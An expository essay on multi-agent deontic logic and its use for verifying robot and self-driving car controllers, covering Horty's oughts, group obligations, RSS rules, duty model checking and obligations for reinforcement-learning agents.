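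m/h ⊨ ⊙[G cstit: A] if and only if K ⊆ |A|ₘ for every optimal choice K of G at m.

The pair of robots has four choices, one for each box in the table. Nobody else is involved, so there is only one background state and the four values can be compared directly. The two optimal choices are those worth 1, in which exactly one robot goes. Both exclude a collision and let one robot through, so the pair ought to see to it that the robots do not collide and that one of them gets through. But the pair has no duty to see to it that the left robot waits, because the left robot goes in one of the optimal choices.

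*Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) recounts Horty's example of two drivers heading towards each other on a single-lane road. The drivers have no time to stop or communicate, and they can swerve in only one direction.

| | Driver β swerves | Driver β continues |
|---|---|---|
| Driver α swerves | 0 (collision) | 1 |
| Driver α continues | 1 | 0 (collision) |

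Again neither driver has a duty to swerve or to continue, but together they ought to see to it that exactly one of them swerves. The drivers are worse off than the robots, because neither driver has an option that is sure to prevent a collision. Horty concludes that after a crash a driver may legitimately regret the choice, but that nobody can blame the driver for it, since either choice could have led to a crash.

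### Judging by what the other agent did

A driver injured in a collision might still say, "I ought to have swerved." Horty defines a second ought, which he calls orthodox, to capture this judgment. In this sense, an agent ought to do what is best given the other agent's actual choice. On the history where both robots enter the corridor, each ought to have waited. Both robots therefore violated their orthodox duties, and if both had met them, there would have been no collision.

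This ought is useful for an inquiry afterwards, but a robot can't apply it if it has to choose before it sees what the other robot does. Agents who all do their duty in this sense also don't always avoid harm. Nair discusses a case by Felix Pinkert in which Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each factory employs 100 people, and another 100 people live by fishing downstream. Waste from one factory is enough to kill all the fish. An owner who produces cleanly while the other pollutes goes out of business. The value of each outcome is the number of people who keep their livelihoods.

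| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

If both owners pollute, Ann is making the best choice given Ben's, because switching to clean production would reduce the total from 200 to 100. The same is true of Ben. Both therefore meet their orthodox duties, yet the fishing community is ruined. Under the dominance ought, neither owner has a duty to pollute or to produce cleanly, because polluting is better if the other pollutes and producing cleanly is better if the other does so. As a pair, they ought to produce cleanly.

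Some moral philosophers have hoped that a group does best when all its members do what they ought, a view Fred Feldman named the "principle of moral harmony". Horty's logic supports only a weaker principle. If one history is better than all the others, each agent's part in it is optimal for that agent. To dominate that part, an alternative would have to do at least as well when everyone else makes the same choices, and no other history is as good as the best one. So the agents' individual duties never rule out the best outcome, but they may not require it.

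### How group and individual duties are related

In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) work out which duties of a group follow from its members' duties, and vice versa. They simplify Horty's models by giving every outcome a value of 1 (ideal) or 0.

The corridor shows that a group can have a duty that none of its members has. A member can also have a duty that the group lacks. In an example adapted from Horty, two robots can each close the same steam valve, and either can prevent an injury by doing so. Each robot ought to close the valve, because closing it is never worse than not closing it and is better if the other robot does nothing. But the pair has three optimal choices: the left robot closes it, the right one does, or both do. So the pair has no duty to see to it that the left robot closes the valve, although the left robot has that duty itself.

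The duties of a group and its members can differ in these ways but can't contradict each other. If a robot ought to see to it that A, no group that includes it ought to see to it that ¬A. Any optimal choice for the group includes a choice for the robot. If the robot's part isn't optimal for the robot, some optimal choice dominates it, and swapping that in gives a combination that is at least as good whatever outsiders do, so it is still optimal for the group. Either way, the group has an optimal choice that satisfies both its own duty and the robot's, which would be impossible if one required A and the other ¬A. The argument also works for values other than 0 and 1, so it covers the corridor.

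Groups that share a member can have conflicting duties. Tamminga and Hindriks imagine a man drowning far from the beach. Angela and Bob can save him if both swim out. Bob and Charlotte can save him if they take a dinghy that only Charlotte can operate. Angela and Bob ought to swim, and Bob and Charlotte ought to take the dinghy, but Bob can't do both. The three as a group have no duty to choose one rescue over the other, because either would save the man. A robot that belongs to two teams could be in Bob's position, and its designers could not find the conflict by checking each team separately.

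### A convention fixed in advance

The robots in the corridor need a rule that distinguishes between them. Suppose their designers adopt the convention that the robot from the left waits. If the left robot is certain to comply, only the bottom row of the table remains. The right robot gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting, so it now has a duty to go:

⊙[right cstit: right goes].

The logic contained this duty in conditional form before any convention existed. Given that the left robot waits, the right robot ought to go, and given that the left robot goes, the right robot ought to wait. The convention determines which condition holds.

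Tamminga and Hindriks would describe this convention as a group plan, which is a set of one or more of the group's optimal choices. A member meets its "member obligation" under a plan by doing its part in any one of those choices. The plan "the left robot waits and the right robot goes" works because it contains only one choice. The plan "one robot waits and the other goes" can fail because it contains two. Both robots could go, each doing its part in a different choice, and they would collide even though both had followed the plan.

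A group's plan is called closed if every combination of members' parts, even parts taken from different choices in the plan, is also in the plan. When all members follow a closed plan, the group meets its duty. In a small model, a designer can check whether a plan is closed by listing the combinations. The designer also needs to check the wording of the rule. "Left" has to refer to one end of the corridor on a shared map, since two robots that meet head-on have opposite lefts.

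Both robots must also know the rule. If the right robot had never heard of it, it would be in the same position as before. Tamminga and Hindriks assume that a plan, once adopted, is common knowledge in the group, so members can act at the same time without waiting to see what the others do. Tamminga and Duijf also require the members to adopt the plan publicly, in *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*.

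A plan can also require less of a robot than its individual duty does. Suppose the plan is for the right robot to close the steam valve and the left one to stay away. If the left robot stays away, it meets its member obligation but violates its individual duty. This saves an unnecessary journey, but if the right robot breaks down, the valve stays open. Where an injury is possible, the designer may prefer to keep both individual duties in force.

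### Laws for many robots

In 1995, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied conventions of this kind for mobile robots, which they called social laws. A social law forbids certain actions in certain states. It should be strict enough to prevent interference but still let every robot do its work. To make this precise, designers choose a set of important states and look for a law that leaves each robot a permitted way to get from any of these states to any other, provided that the other robots obey the law. Finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

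For robots on a square grid, one simple law makes every robot follow the same one-way loop, which passes through every square once, and move one square at each step. Such a loop exists if the grid has an even number of rows. Because the robots all move at the same speed, those that start on different squares never collide. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, a robot can reach any destination within 99 steps. The most direct route would never take more than 18, so the law prevents collisions but can make trips much longer.

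The law also depends on every robot obeying it. If one robot stops, the one behind will hit it on the next step unless there is a gap between them.

### When a robot breaks the law

Pigozzi and van der Torre list fifteen challenges for deontic logic, including how to derive an agent's obligations when it can't assume that others will comply with theirs. In the corridor, the right robot has a duty to go only if it can assume that the left robot will comply. If the left robot might go anyway, neither choice dominates and the duty disappears. If the right robot weighs the outcomes by their probabilities, it ought to go only if it thinks the chance that the left robot will go is below one in twelve. If a collision were worth −1,000, that chance would have to be below one in 1,002.

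Later logics of normative systems can test how much obedience a law needs. The designer chooses a set of robots that are assumed to comply, and deletes from the model only the forbidden steps of those robots. The rest keep all their options. A model checker then tests whether the harm can still occur. Applied to "the left robot waits and the right robot goes", the test gives these results:

| Robots assumed to comply | Can they collide? | Is one sure to get through? |
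|---|---|---|
| Both | no | yes |
| Left only | no | no |
| Right only | yes | no |
| Neither | yes | no |

Safety depends entirely on the left robot. The right robot's obedience only keeps deliveries moving, and it causes a collision if the left robot breaks the law.

A better law would give the right robot a fallback duty. For example, it might enter only after the left robot has stopped and locked its wheels until the corridor is clear. If the left robot drives in anyway, a compliant right robot stays out. If the right robot drives in anyway, a compliant left robot is standing still at its own end. Either robot's obedience is therefore enough to prevent a collision in the corridor. However, each trip would take slightly longer, and the right robot would need a reliable way to detect the lock.

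With ten robots, there are 1,024 possible sets of compliant robots to test. A designer who only wants the law to prevent the harm even if any one robot breaks it needs to test just the ten sets that leave out one robot. If the harm can't occur in any of these ten cases, it can't occur when all the robots comply, because making another robot comply only removes steps from the model.

### Who is answerable for the collision?

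Suppose the robots had no convention and collided. Tamminga and Hindriks hold that an individual or a group is blameworthy only if it failed to fulfil an obligation. On this view neither robot can be to blame, because each did its duty. The pair did fail in a duty, so it may be to blame, although a failure can be excused.

Individualists think that every such statement about a group must reduce to statements about its members. They could point out that member obligations are obligations of individuals, so a failed plan can be traced to whoever did not follow it. This is correct for a closed plan, but Tamminga and Hindriks reply that members can work out these obligations only by starting from what the group ought to do. A group can also meet its duty when its members fail to meet theirs. If the convention says that the left robot waits and the right one goes, but the left goes and the right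 waits, both have broken the plan and the pair has still met its duty.

Their reply is convincing about the logic, but it leaves open which collections of agents can have duties. In their models, any collection can. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson hold that several agents have a moral obligation together only if each can view the situation from the group's perspective and has at least a general capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do together. Two robots that plan only their own routes would not meet these conditions, so on this account the pair would have no moral obligation. The formula ⊙[{left, right} cstit: no collision] would still be true, but only as a statement about which joint choices are best. Blomberg and Petersson also hold, unlike Tamminga and Hindriks, that a group's moral obligation doesn't imply that any individual is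 obliged to contribute.

For machines, it makes more sense to look at who could have supplied the convention. Suppose one designer controls both robots and decides beforehand whether to install a rule. Without a rule, the outcome may be −10, 0 or 1. With "left waits" or "right waits", and robots that comply, it is 1. Installing either rule therefore dominates installing none, so under Horty's logic the designer has an individual duty to see to it that the robots have a rule. If the designer installs none and the robots collide, the collision can be traced to a duty the designer broke before the robots reached the corridor.

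This answer is less satisfactory when the robots come from different manufacturers. The robots collide if both manufacturers program them to go first, and block the corridor if both program them to wait. The same table of outcomes applies to the manufacturers as to their robots, and unless one can find out what the other has chosen, neither has a duty to give way. They need a common standard, as drivers need rules about right of way.

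## Can these logics show whether a self-driving car's rules and controller prevent collisions?

Human drivers have rules about right of way, but they also have a vaguer duty of care, to take reasonable care when doing things that could harm others. A self-driving car needs a more exact version of this duty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed one, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), for the driving-technology company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then translated some of the RSS rules into dominance act utilitarianism (DAU), the logic built on Horty's dominance ought, and wrote a program that checks which duties a car's controller has.

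### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS is meant to replace safety arguments based on test mileage. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the tests after any change to the planning software.

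No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident. It has five rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Never cut in recklessly.
3. Wait to be given the right of way instead of taking it.
4. Take extra care where the view is restricted.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

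Mathematical definitions make these rules precise. For the first, the rear car has to keep a safe distance, which depends on its speed v, the front car's speed w and four other numbers. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and might accelerate at up to a in that time, after which it brakes at b or harder. It assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B. The safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

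or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are how far the rear car may travel before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels. For example, suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, ρ is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car may need 69.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance is 44.4 metres.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must give the "proper response", which is to brake at b or harder once the response time is over. This prevents a crash because the gap was safe just before. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short, so the rear car never hits the front one. With similar definitions for sideways movement, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a multi-lane road if every car always responds properly.

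The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B. If the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and the rear car may hit it. Without such a limit, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic would move very slowly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

A car can also follow RSS and still hit someone. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* still requires the car to swerve if this would avoid the crash without causing another, even if that breaks rules about lane markings.

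### Preventing a crash or refraining from one

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out speeds and distances because they want to analyse the part of the software that chooses actions such as changing lanes. They also leave out rules 4 and 5, which they consider too vague to formalise, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the evasive manoeuvres that rule 5 requires.

Let φ mean that car α hits the car ahead. The first rule then has two plausible translations:

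- Duty to prevent: ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]. The car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead.
- Duty to refrain: ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]. The car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring about the crash.

A duty to prevent the crash implies a duty to refrain from causing it, but the converse is not true. Suppose α is behind a lorry and can either brake or keep its speed, and the values make braking the only optimal choice unless a crash is already certain.

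| Situation | Duty to prevent | Duty to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rules out a crash, keeping speed makes it certain | α must brake | α must brake |
| Braking rules out a crash, keeping speed risks one | α must brake | α may do either |
| Braking might avoid a crash, keeping speed makes it certain | no such duty | α must brake |
| A crash is certain either way | no such duty | α may do either |

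In this logic an agent can always do what it ought to do, so the duty to prevent a crash disappears when the crash is unavoidable. The duty to refrain from causing the crash remains, but α meets that duty whatever it does, since nobody can deliberately bring about something that is already settled. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote that the duty to prevent the crash stays in force and cannot be met. In 2021 they correctly wrote that it lapses.

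In the second row, a car bound only by the duty to refrain may drive far too close to the lorry, because the lorry might not brake. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a faster, lower-level controller could keep the car from colliding, but this leaves the most important part of the rule to another program. In the third row, braking is the only chance of avoiding a crash, but the duty to prevent no longer applies because braking might not work. A designer who wants the car to brake in all of the first three situations needs both formulas.

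The second rule becomes a duty for α to see to it that α never cuts in recklessly, so what it forbids depends on how the designer defines "reckless". RSS defines the word by distances and speeds, which the logical version omits.

### Right of way

For the third rule, let p mean that α drives through the place where the cars' paths cross, and y that every other car gives way to α. The car takes the right of way if it goes without everyone giving way, so the first attempt at a formula is

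⊙[α cstit: ¬(p ∧ ¬y)].

This means that α ought to see to it that either it stays out or everyone else gives way. Now suppose α skids on a wet road and can't stop. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove a general principle that applies here:

(⊙[α cstit: A ∨ B] ∧ □¬A) → ⊙[α cstit: B].

If α ought to ensure A or B, and A has become impossible, then α ought to ensure B. The skidding car can no longer stay out, so it ought to see to it that everyone else gives way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider this unreasonable, because α has no control over the other cars. They replace the formula with

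⊙[α cstit: always (¬g → ¬p)],

where g means that α has been granted the right of way. They describe this as a more passive attitude: a car that has not been granted the right of way does not go.

But ¬g → ¬p is equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, so the same principle applies to the new formula. If α is skidding through the junction, it now ought to see to it that it is granted the right of way. The repair therefore rewords the duty without removing it.

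The odd duty is less of a threat than it seems, because α can't have a duty that it is unable to fulfil. If α has no power over the other cars and nobody has given way, both formulas are simply false during the skid. The difficulty arises if a designer insists that the rule hold at every moment, or if the car has some means of making others stop. A better repair would apply the duty only while the car can still stay out:

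◇[α cstit: ¬p] → ⊙[α cstit: ¬p ∨ g].

The definition of "granted" also needs care, because a green light alone must not make g true. Mobileye's *paving the way toward safer roads for all* describes a car that has a green light but is blocked by another vehicle, which may have run a red light. Under RSS, the car still must not hit that vehicle.

Some car must also get the right of way, or traffic will stop. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as a duty of all the cars, as a group, to see to it that at least one of them is granted the right of way. The formula should require exactly one when paths cross, because otherwise two cars could both have the right of way, and the prohibition would let them drive into each other.

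Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a sixth rule, that a car need not wait for a perfect gap before changing lanes. They base it on a passage that criticises overcautious driving. In 2020 they treated the rule as a duty not to commit to waiting for the right of way, and in 2021 as a permission. The duty is hard to combine with the third rule, which forbids going without the right of way. In 2020 they claimed that both can hold if every optimal choice includes a history on which the car goes without the right of way. But under the dominance ought, one such history is enough to cancel the duty in the third rule, and the 2021 paper no longer includes the claim.

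RSS itself avoids this conflict by using safe distances. A car without priority may join a busy road as long as the approaching car can still stop in time. If g meant that the approaching car has enough room to stop, a car could obey the third rule without waiting for anyone to slow down.

### Helping to cause a crash between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also argue that RSS allows a self-driving car to facilitate accidents between other cars. For example, a car might brake repeatedly, causing the car behind it to brake too and a third car to hit the second. Let φ now mean that the two other cars crash. The argument has four steps.

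1. If α facilitates the crash, then [α dstit: φ].
2. If α refrains from facilitating it, then [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]. RSS allows α to refrain from refraining, which is [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]].
3. Refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing: [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]] ↔ [α dstit: φ].
4. RSS therefore allows α to facilitate the crash.

The third step is a theorem of Horty's logic: an agent α refrains from refraining from bringing about φ exactly when it brings about φ. An agent refrains from bringing about φ when its choice does not bring about φ but another of its choices would. If α refrains from refraining, it could have refrained, so at least one of its choices would bring about φ. Its actual choice must be one of these, since otherwise it would be refraining. Conversely, if α brings about φ, then φ was not already settled, so α had another choice that did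 not guarantee φ. It would have refrained by making that choice, so it refrains from refraining.

The first step is the weak one because the dstit operator requires α's choice to guarantee the crash, whereas facilitating a crash usually only makes it possible. Suppose, for example, that β drives behind α, and γ drives behind β. If α brakes repeatedly, so does β, and γ hits β if γ's driver isn't paying attention.

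| | γ's driver pays attention | γ's driver does not pay attention |
|---|---|---|
| α brakes repeatedly | no crash | γ hits β |
| α drives steadily | no crash | no crash |

By braking, α facilitates the crash in the ordinary sense, but [α dstit: φ] is false in all four cases, because γ's driver could have prevented the crash by paying attention. It is also false in all four that α refrains from refraining. The equivalence holds, but it doesn't apply to the kind of accident that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use to introduce the argument.

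A formula for facilitating should be true when α leaves the crash possible although it could have ruled it out:

[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬φ]].

This means that α refrains from preventing the crash. It is true in the top row of the table and false in the bottom row. But it is too broad to forbid outright, because if α could prevent a crash by parking across the road, driving past would count as facilitating the crash. A usable rule would need to specify what α contributes to the crash, for example by comparing α's action with normal driving.

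The second step is also doubtful. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite two remarks by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues as evidence that RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining. These remarks describe a calculation in which the car works out its proper response to each nearby car separately and then obeys the strictest limit. They do not state that helping to cause a crash between others is acceptable.

Other evidence supports the conclusion better. Mobileye considered a principle of "blame transitivity", under which whoever starts a chain of collisions is responsible for all of them, but chose to leave it out. A car's duty to make evasive manoeuvres also covers only collisions that the car itself might be in. In the braking example, γ was following too closely to stop in time, so γ is responsible under RSS. α breaks no rule as long as it brakes no harder than the permitted maximum and stays clear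 of the others.

One defence of RSS is that there would be no crash if γ also followed the rules, but self-driving cars share the road with people who often drive too close. A stronger defence is that a duty to prevent chains of accidents could create conflicts. α might have to speed up because a car is approaching fast from behind, and slow down because the car ahead is braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the calculations separate to avoid such contradictions, and their proof of safety relies on this. RSS probably needs a rule against careless driving that endangers others indirectly, but adding one would require new calculations and a new proof.

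### Checking a controller for duties

Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, which is a set of states with transitions between them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define a stit automaton, in which each transition also has a weight. An accumulation function combines the weights along a run into a single value, such as their minimum, their long-run average or a discounted sum, in which later weights count for less.

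Unrolling the automaton from a given state produces a tree of the kind Horty uses. Each action available in that state is a choice, and each infinite run is a history. To find out whether the car has a duty to see to it that A, the model checker does the following:

1. For each available action, it builds a version of the automaton in which the car takes that action first.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest value of any run of that version.
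3. It discards an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of another action.
4. It tests whether A is true on every run that starts with a remaining action. If it is, the car has the duty.

For example, suppose the car can brake, keep its speed or accelerate.

| First action | Lowest value | Highest value | Does every run avoid a crash at the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 6 | 9 | yes |
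| Keep speed | 4 | 7 | yes |
| Accelerate | 1 | 3 | no |

The checker discards accelerating because its highest value, 3, is lower than braking's lowest value, 6. It retains braking and maintaining speed because their ranges overlap. Both guarantee no crash at the next step, so the car has a duty to avoid a crash at that step. It has no duty to brake, because maintaining speed is also optimal. If A contains a dstit operator, the checker also tests whether the outcome was already settled.

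For a discounted sum, the checker finds the highest value by assuming that every uncertain transition goes as well as possible. It finds the lowest by reversing the sign of the weights and repeating the calculation. An undiscounted sum of positive weights would not work, because every infinite run would have infinite value and every future would be ideal.

The minimum suits a designer who wants to value a run by its most dangerous moment, such as the shortest time to collision. But if the past counts, no choice made after a near miss at half a second can raise the minimum above that. A choice that keeps the car one second from a collision then has the same value as one that keeps it four seconds away, so the car no longer has any duty to prefer the safer one. The checker avoids this by ignoring everything before the state it examines. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that for discounted sums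 and long-run averages, it makes no difference whether the past counts.

Comparing whole ranges also differs from Horty's method, which compares choices separately for each thing the other agents might do. In the version of the steam valve example where closing is worth 4 or 8 and leaving it open is worth 0 or 6, Horty's method gives the robot a duty to close the valve. A checker that compares ranges keeps both choices because the ranges overlap, so it reports no duty.

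Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that their algorithm is correct, but the proof treats one choice as better than another only if its whole range of values is higher. This matches Horty's definition when there are no other agents whose choices count as background states. With other agents, the algorithm never discards an optimal choice, but it may keep a dominated one. Any duty it reports therefore holds, but it can miss duties that depend on comparing choices separately in each background state.

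The running time is at most proportional to

σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ|),

where σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, |T| is the size of the automaton, c is the cost of finding the lowest and highest values, and |φ| is the length of the formula. Time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the formula, which is tolerable because most duties are short. Traffic is a bigger problem. Five cars with ten states each have up to 100,000 joint states. Conditional duties are harder still, because the checker has to follow every possible run for as many steps as the condition covers. With four transitions from each state and a condition that covers ten steps, there can be over a million runs.

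### A car joining a highway

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the checker in Python, using the existing program nuXmv to test the temporal formulas. They tried it on a controller for joining and leaving a highway, adapted from one Alain Girault published in 2004. Girault had shown that if every car uses his controller, there are no collisions, and each car either completes its manoeuvre or safely abandons it.

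In the first model, another driver can act recklessly at almost any time, so a collision is possible from every state except the one where the car has given up entering the highway. The checker confirmed that the car can enter the highway, can reach the exit lane within four steps, and has at least one possible future without a collision. The last result is a very weak test of safety, because most reckless drivers also have at least one possible future without a collision.

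The car has no duty to see to it that it never collides, except in the state where it has given up. It also has no duty to avoid a collision at the next step. In both cases another car could hit it whatever it does, so no choice guarantees safety. Adding the condition "given that no collision ever happens" does not create the duty. The condition affects which histories the checker compares, but the car's choice must still guarantee safety by itself.

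These results are compatible with Girault's, because his cover the case where every car uses the controller. Nor do these results show that the controller drives badly, since even a perfectly careful car would fail the same test if somebody else could run into it.

The second model gives the car more choice than the first model did, and the other driver less. When the car is about to pass a highway entry, it can yield or not yield. A collision happens only if it does not yield and the other driver is aggressive. The weights strongly favoured yielding at first, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed them so that not yielding was also optimal. The table shows the results for the state where the car is about to pass the entry.

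| What the checker tested | First model | Second model, weights favour yielding | Second model, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to avoid a collision at the next step | false | true | false |
| May do something other than deliberately wait for the right of way | true | false | true |
| May deliberately ensure that it does not wait | false | false | true |

In the middle column, yielding is the only optimal action and it rules out a collision at the next step, so the car has a duty to avoid one. With the new weights, the car has the same available actions and yielding still prevents a collision, but the duty disappears because yielding no longer ranks above the alternative.

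The permission in the second row is true in the first model because every run from that state involves waiting for the right of way. The car therefore can't wait deliberately, and the formula counts that inability as permission to do something else. An overseer who saw only "true" might wrongly think the car was free to merge assertively.

Even in the second model, the car has no duty at the start of its journey to see to it that it never collides. Its first action can't guarantee its later ones, so in some possible future it doesn't yield and crashes. Similarly, the surgeon had no duty in the morning to ensure that he operated at noon.

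The weights can also remove a useful permission. Suppose the vehicle is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. In the first model, it is allowed to. In the second, weights that make courteous cruising optimal keep it on the highway for at least one more step, so it can lose that permission even if the designer wrote no rule against leaving early.

### A duty to yield does not make the car yield

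The checker shows which duties follow from a controller's weights, but not whether the car fulfils them. In the middle column of the table, the car ought to avoid a collision, but the model still contains a run in which it fails to yield and then crashes. To conclude that the car will yield, a designer must also assume that its controller always chooses an optimal action. The hospital proof needed a similar assumption about its robots.

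If the controller does choose by these weights, the check can reveal a dangerous mistake in them before anyone builds the car. When the duty to avoid a collision disappears, the designer knows that at least one optimal action allows a crash, and the controller might choose it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare this process to adjusting the rewards of a learning system, and suggest that later software could automatically choose weights that produce the duties a designer wants.

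Not every duty the checker finds is a sensible instruction, because whatever all the optimal actions guarantee becomes a duty. In an overtaking example from 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that if staying in lane is the only optimal choice and happens to limit the motor's energy consumption, the car also ought to limit it. Nobody intended that duty, and it may disappear if the designer changes the motor.

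Showing that a car avoids collisions requires a proof about how it moves. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that cars following the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules for driving in line do not collide. The proof uses no operator for duty. It is carried out in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that can handle software decisions and continuous motion together. The method then translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Tests in simulation can check whether the simulated cars behave as the model assumes and can reveal mistakes in versions that have not yet been verified.

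The two approaches could be combined by changing the car's duty. In the highway model, "never collide" fails as a duty because it depends on other drivers. The proper response in RSS limits the car's own acceleration and braking, and the car can obey these limits by itself if its brakes work. A designer could check that the weights give the car a duty to respond properly, and prove separately that the controller does so. The RSS proof would then rule out collisions with other cars that also follow the rules, as long as nobody brakes harder than B.

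## Can a robot that learns be held to its duties?

Girault wrote down what his highway controller does in each state. In reinforcement learning, engineers write only a reward, which is a number the robot receives after each step. The robot tries actions, records the rewards, and gradually settles on a policy, which assigns an action to every state. If the trained robot carries acid past a school, it does so because that route brought more reward than the others, not because someone wrote a rule telling it to.

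*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes a simulated drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. The drone moves one square at a time. Each move has a 70% chance of success, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in a different direction. It gains 10 points for reaching the hospital and loses 1 point on any other square, so it learns the shortest route, which crosses a children's playground. The designers could add a penalty for the playground to the reward, but with more conflicts of this kind, the balance between penalties and rewards would become increasingly arbitrary. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead state the duty in a separate formula.

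### Duties from expected reward

The drone's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads to each state. An MDP unfolds into a stit model much as the car's automaton did, with actions as choices and complete runs as histories. Each visit to a state becomes a new moment, so a square the drone visits three times on one flight becomes three moments. The value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where R(s) is the reward for state s and γ is a number below 1.

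Other agents have no choices of their own in this model. Their behaviour is part of the transition probabilities.

Expected act utilitarianism (EAU), which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced in 2022, ranks choices in this tree by their expected value:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × (the highest Q(K′) of any choice K′ at m′).

The sum covers every moment m′ that can follow K. A choice is therefore worth the average of the best the agent can do at each of these moments, weighted by probability. The ought works like the dominance ought, but with the highest-valued choices in place of the undominated ones:

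m/h ⊨ ⊙ₑ[α cstit: A] if and only if K ⊆ |A|ₘ for every choice K of α at m with the highest Q(K).

A choice is optimal in the tree exactly when the corresponding action is optimal in the MDP. Likewise, a strategy, which fixes the agent's choices at all later moments, is optimal exactly when the corresponding policy is. Designers can therefore use existing MDP tools to work out a learning robot's duties.

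However, this ought does not assume that the agent will act well later. Suppose α can choose K₁ or K₂, and K₂ is worth 7.5. K₁ leads to a later choice between K₃, which is worth 10 and guarantees A, and K₄, which is worth 6.8 and does not guarantee A. K₁ is the best choice, but α has no duty to see to it that A, because it might later choose K₄.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a strategic ought, modelled on one of Horty's. The formula ⊙ₑ[α s-stit: A] is true if A holds on every history that can occur under an optimal strategy. In the example, α now has the duty, because its optimal strategy is to choose K₁ and then K₃.

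The wind creates a further difficulty, because no strategy is certain to keep the drone away from the playground. The best one succeeds with a probability of 0.998. The duty therefore contains a threshold:

⊙ₑ[drone s-stit: P≥0.75(never playground)].

In words, the drone ought to follow a strategy that gives it at least a 75% chance of never flying over the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose 0.75 for their experiments and say that in practice the number should come from a risk analysis. That threshold seems far too low when biohazardous material and children are involved, since one flight in four could still cross the playground.

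### Checking which duties the robot has

To check such a formula, their program does the following:

1. It calculates the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. It deletes every action that this policy does not choose, so that only chance determines what happens next.
3. It uses Storm, an existing model checker for probabilities, to test whether the formula inside the ought is true of what remains.

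By definition, the robot has a duty only if every optimal policy satisfies the formula. When several policies tie for best, the program keeps only one, so it can report a duty that the robot does not have. A single tie can remove a duty, as it did in the highway model. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the program could test every optimal policy instead.

The largest model they checked describes a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright by moving back and forth. The motion is continuous, so they used a finite approximation based on recorded runs, with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and over three million transitions. They tested 20 formulas about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart. For the seven whose times they list, checking for a duty took 20 to 25 seconds. Checking whether any strategy could guarantee the same result took 47 to 64 seconds, probably because the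 program could not delete any actions first.

The check applies to the best policy for the model, which may not be the one the robot learned. If training ends before the robot reaches the best policy, the robot can have a duty and not fulfil it. A designer could test for this by running the second and third steps on the learned policy. Both results also depend on how closely the finite model matches the robot.

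### Changing the policy without changing the reward

The drone's best policy earns 142 points on average and almost always crosses the playground. A second program changes the policy but leaves the reward alone. The policy now gives each action in each state a probability, so the program can adjust it gradually. It calculates which small changes would do most to keep the drone away from the playground, and which would do most to increase its reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of using this information:

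- Line search blends the safest policy with the best-paid one in 100 different proportions, and keeps the best-paid blend that meets the threshold.
- The average method makes changes halfway between the safest direction and the best-paid one.
- The alternating method makes the policy safer while it is below the threshold, and increases the reward while it is above.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
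|---|---|---|
| Best-paid policy | almost 0 | 142 |
| Line search | almost 1 | about 110 |
| Average method | almost 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating method | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

Line search returned the safest policy, because every blend that met the threshold had a lower reward. The average method also made the drone much safer than the formula required. With the alternating method, the duty reduced the drone's reward by about 15%. But the probability kept moving above and below 0.75, so a designer has to save a policy from a step when it was above the threshold.

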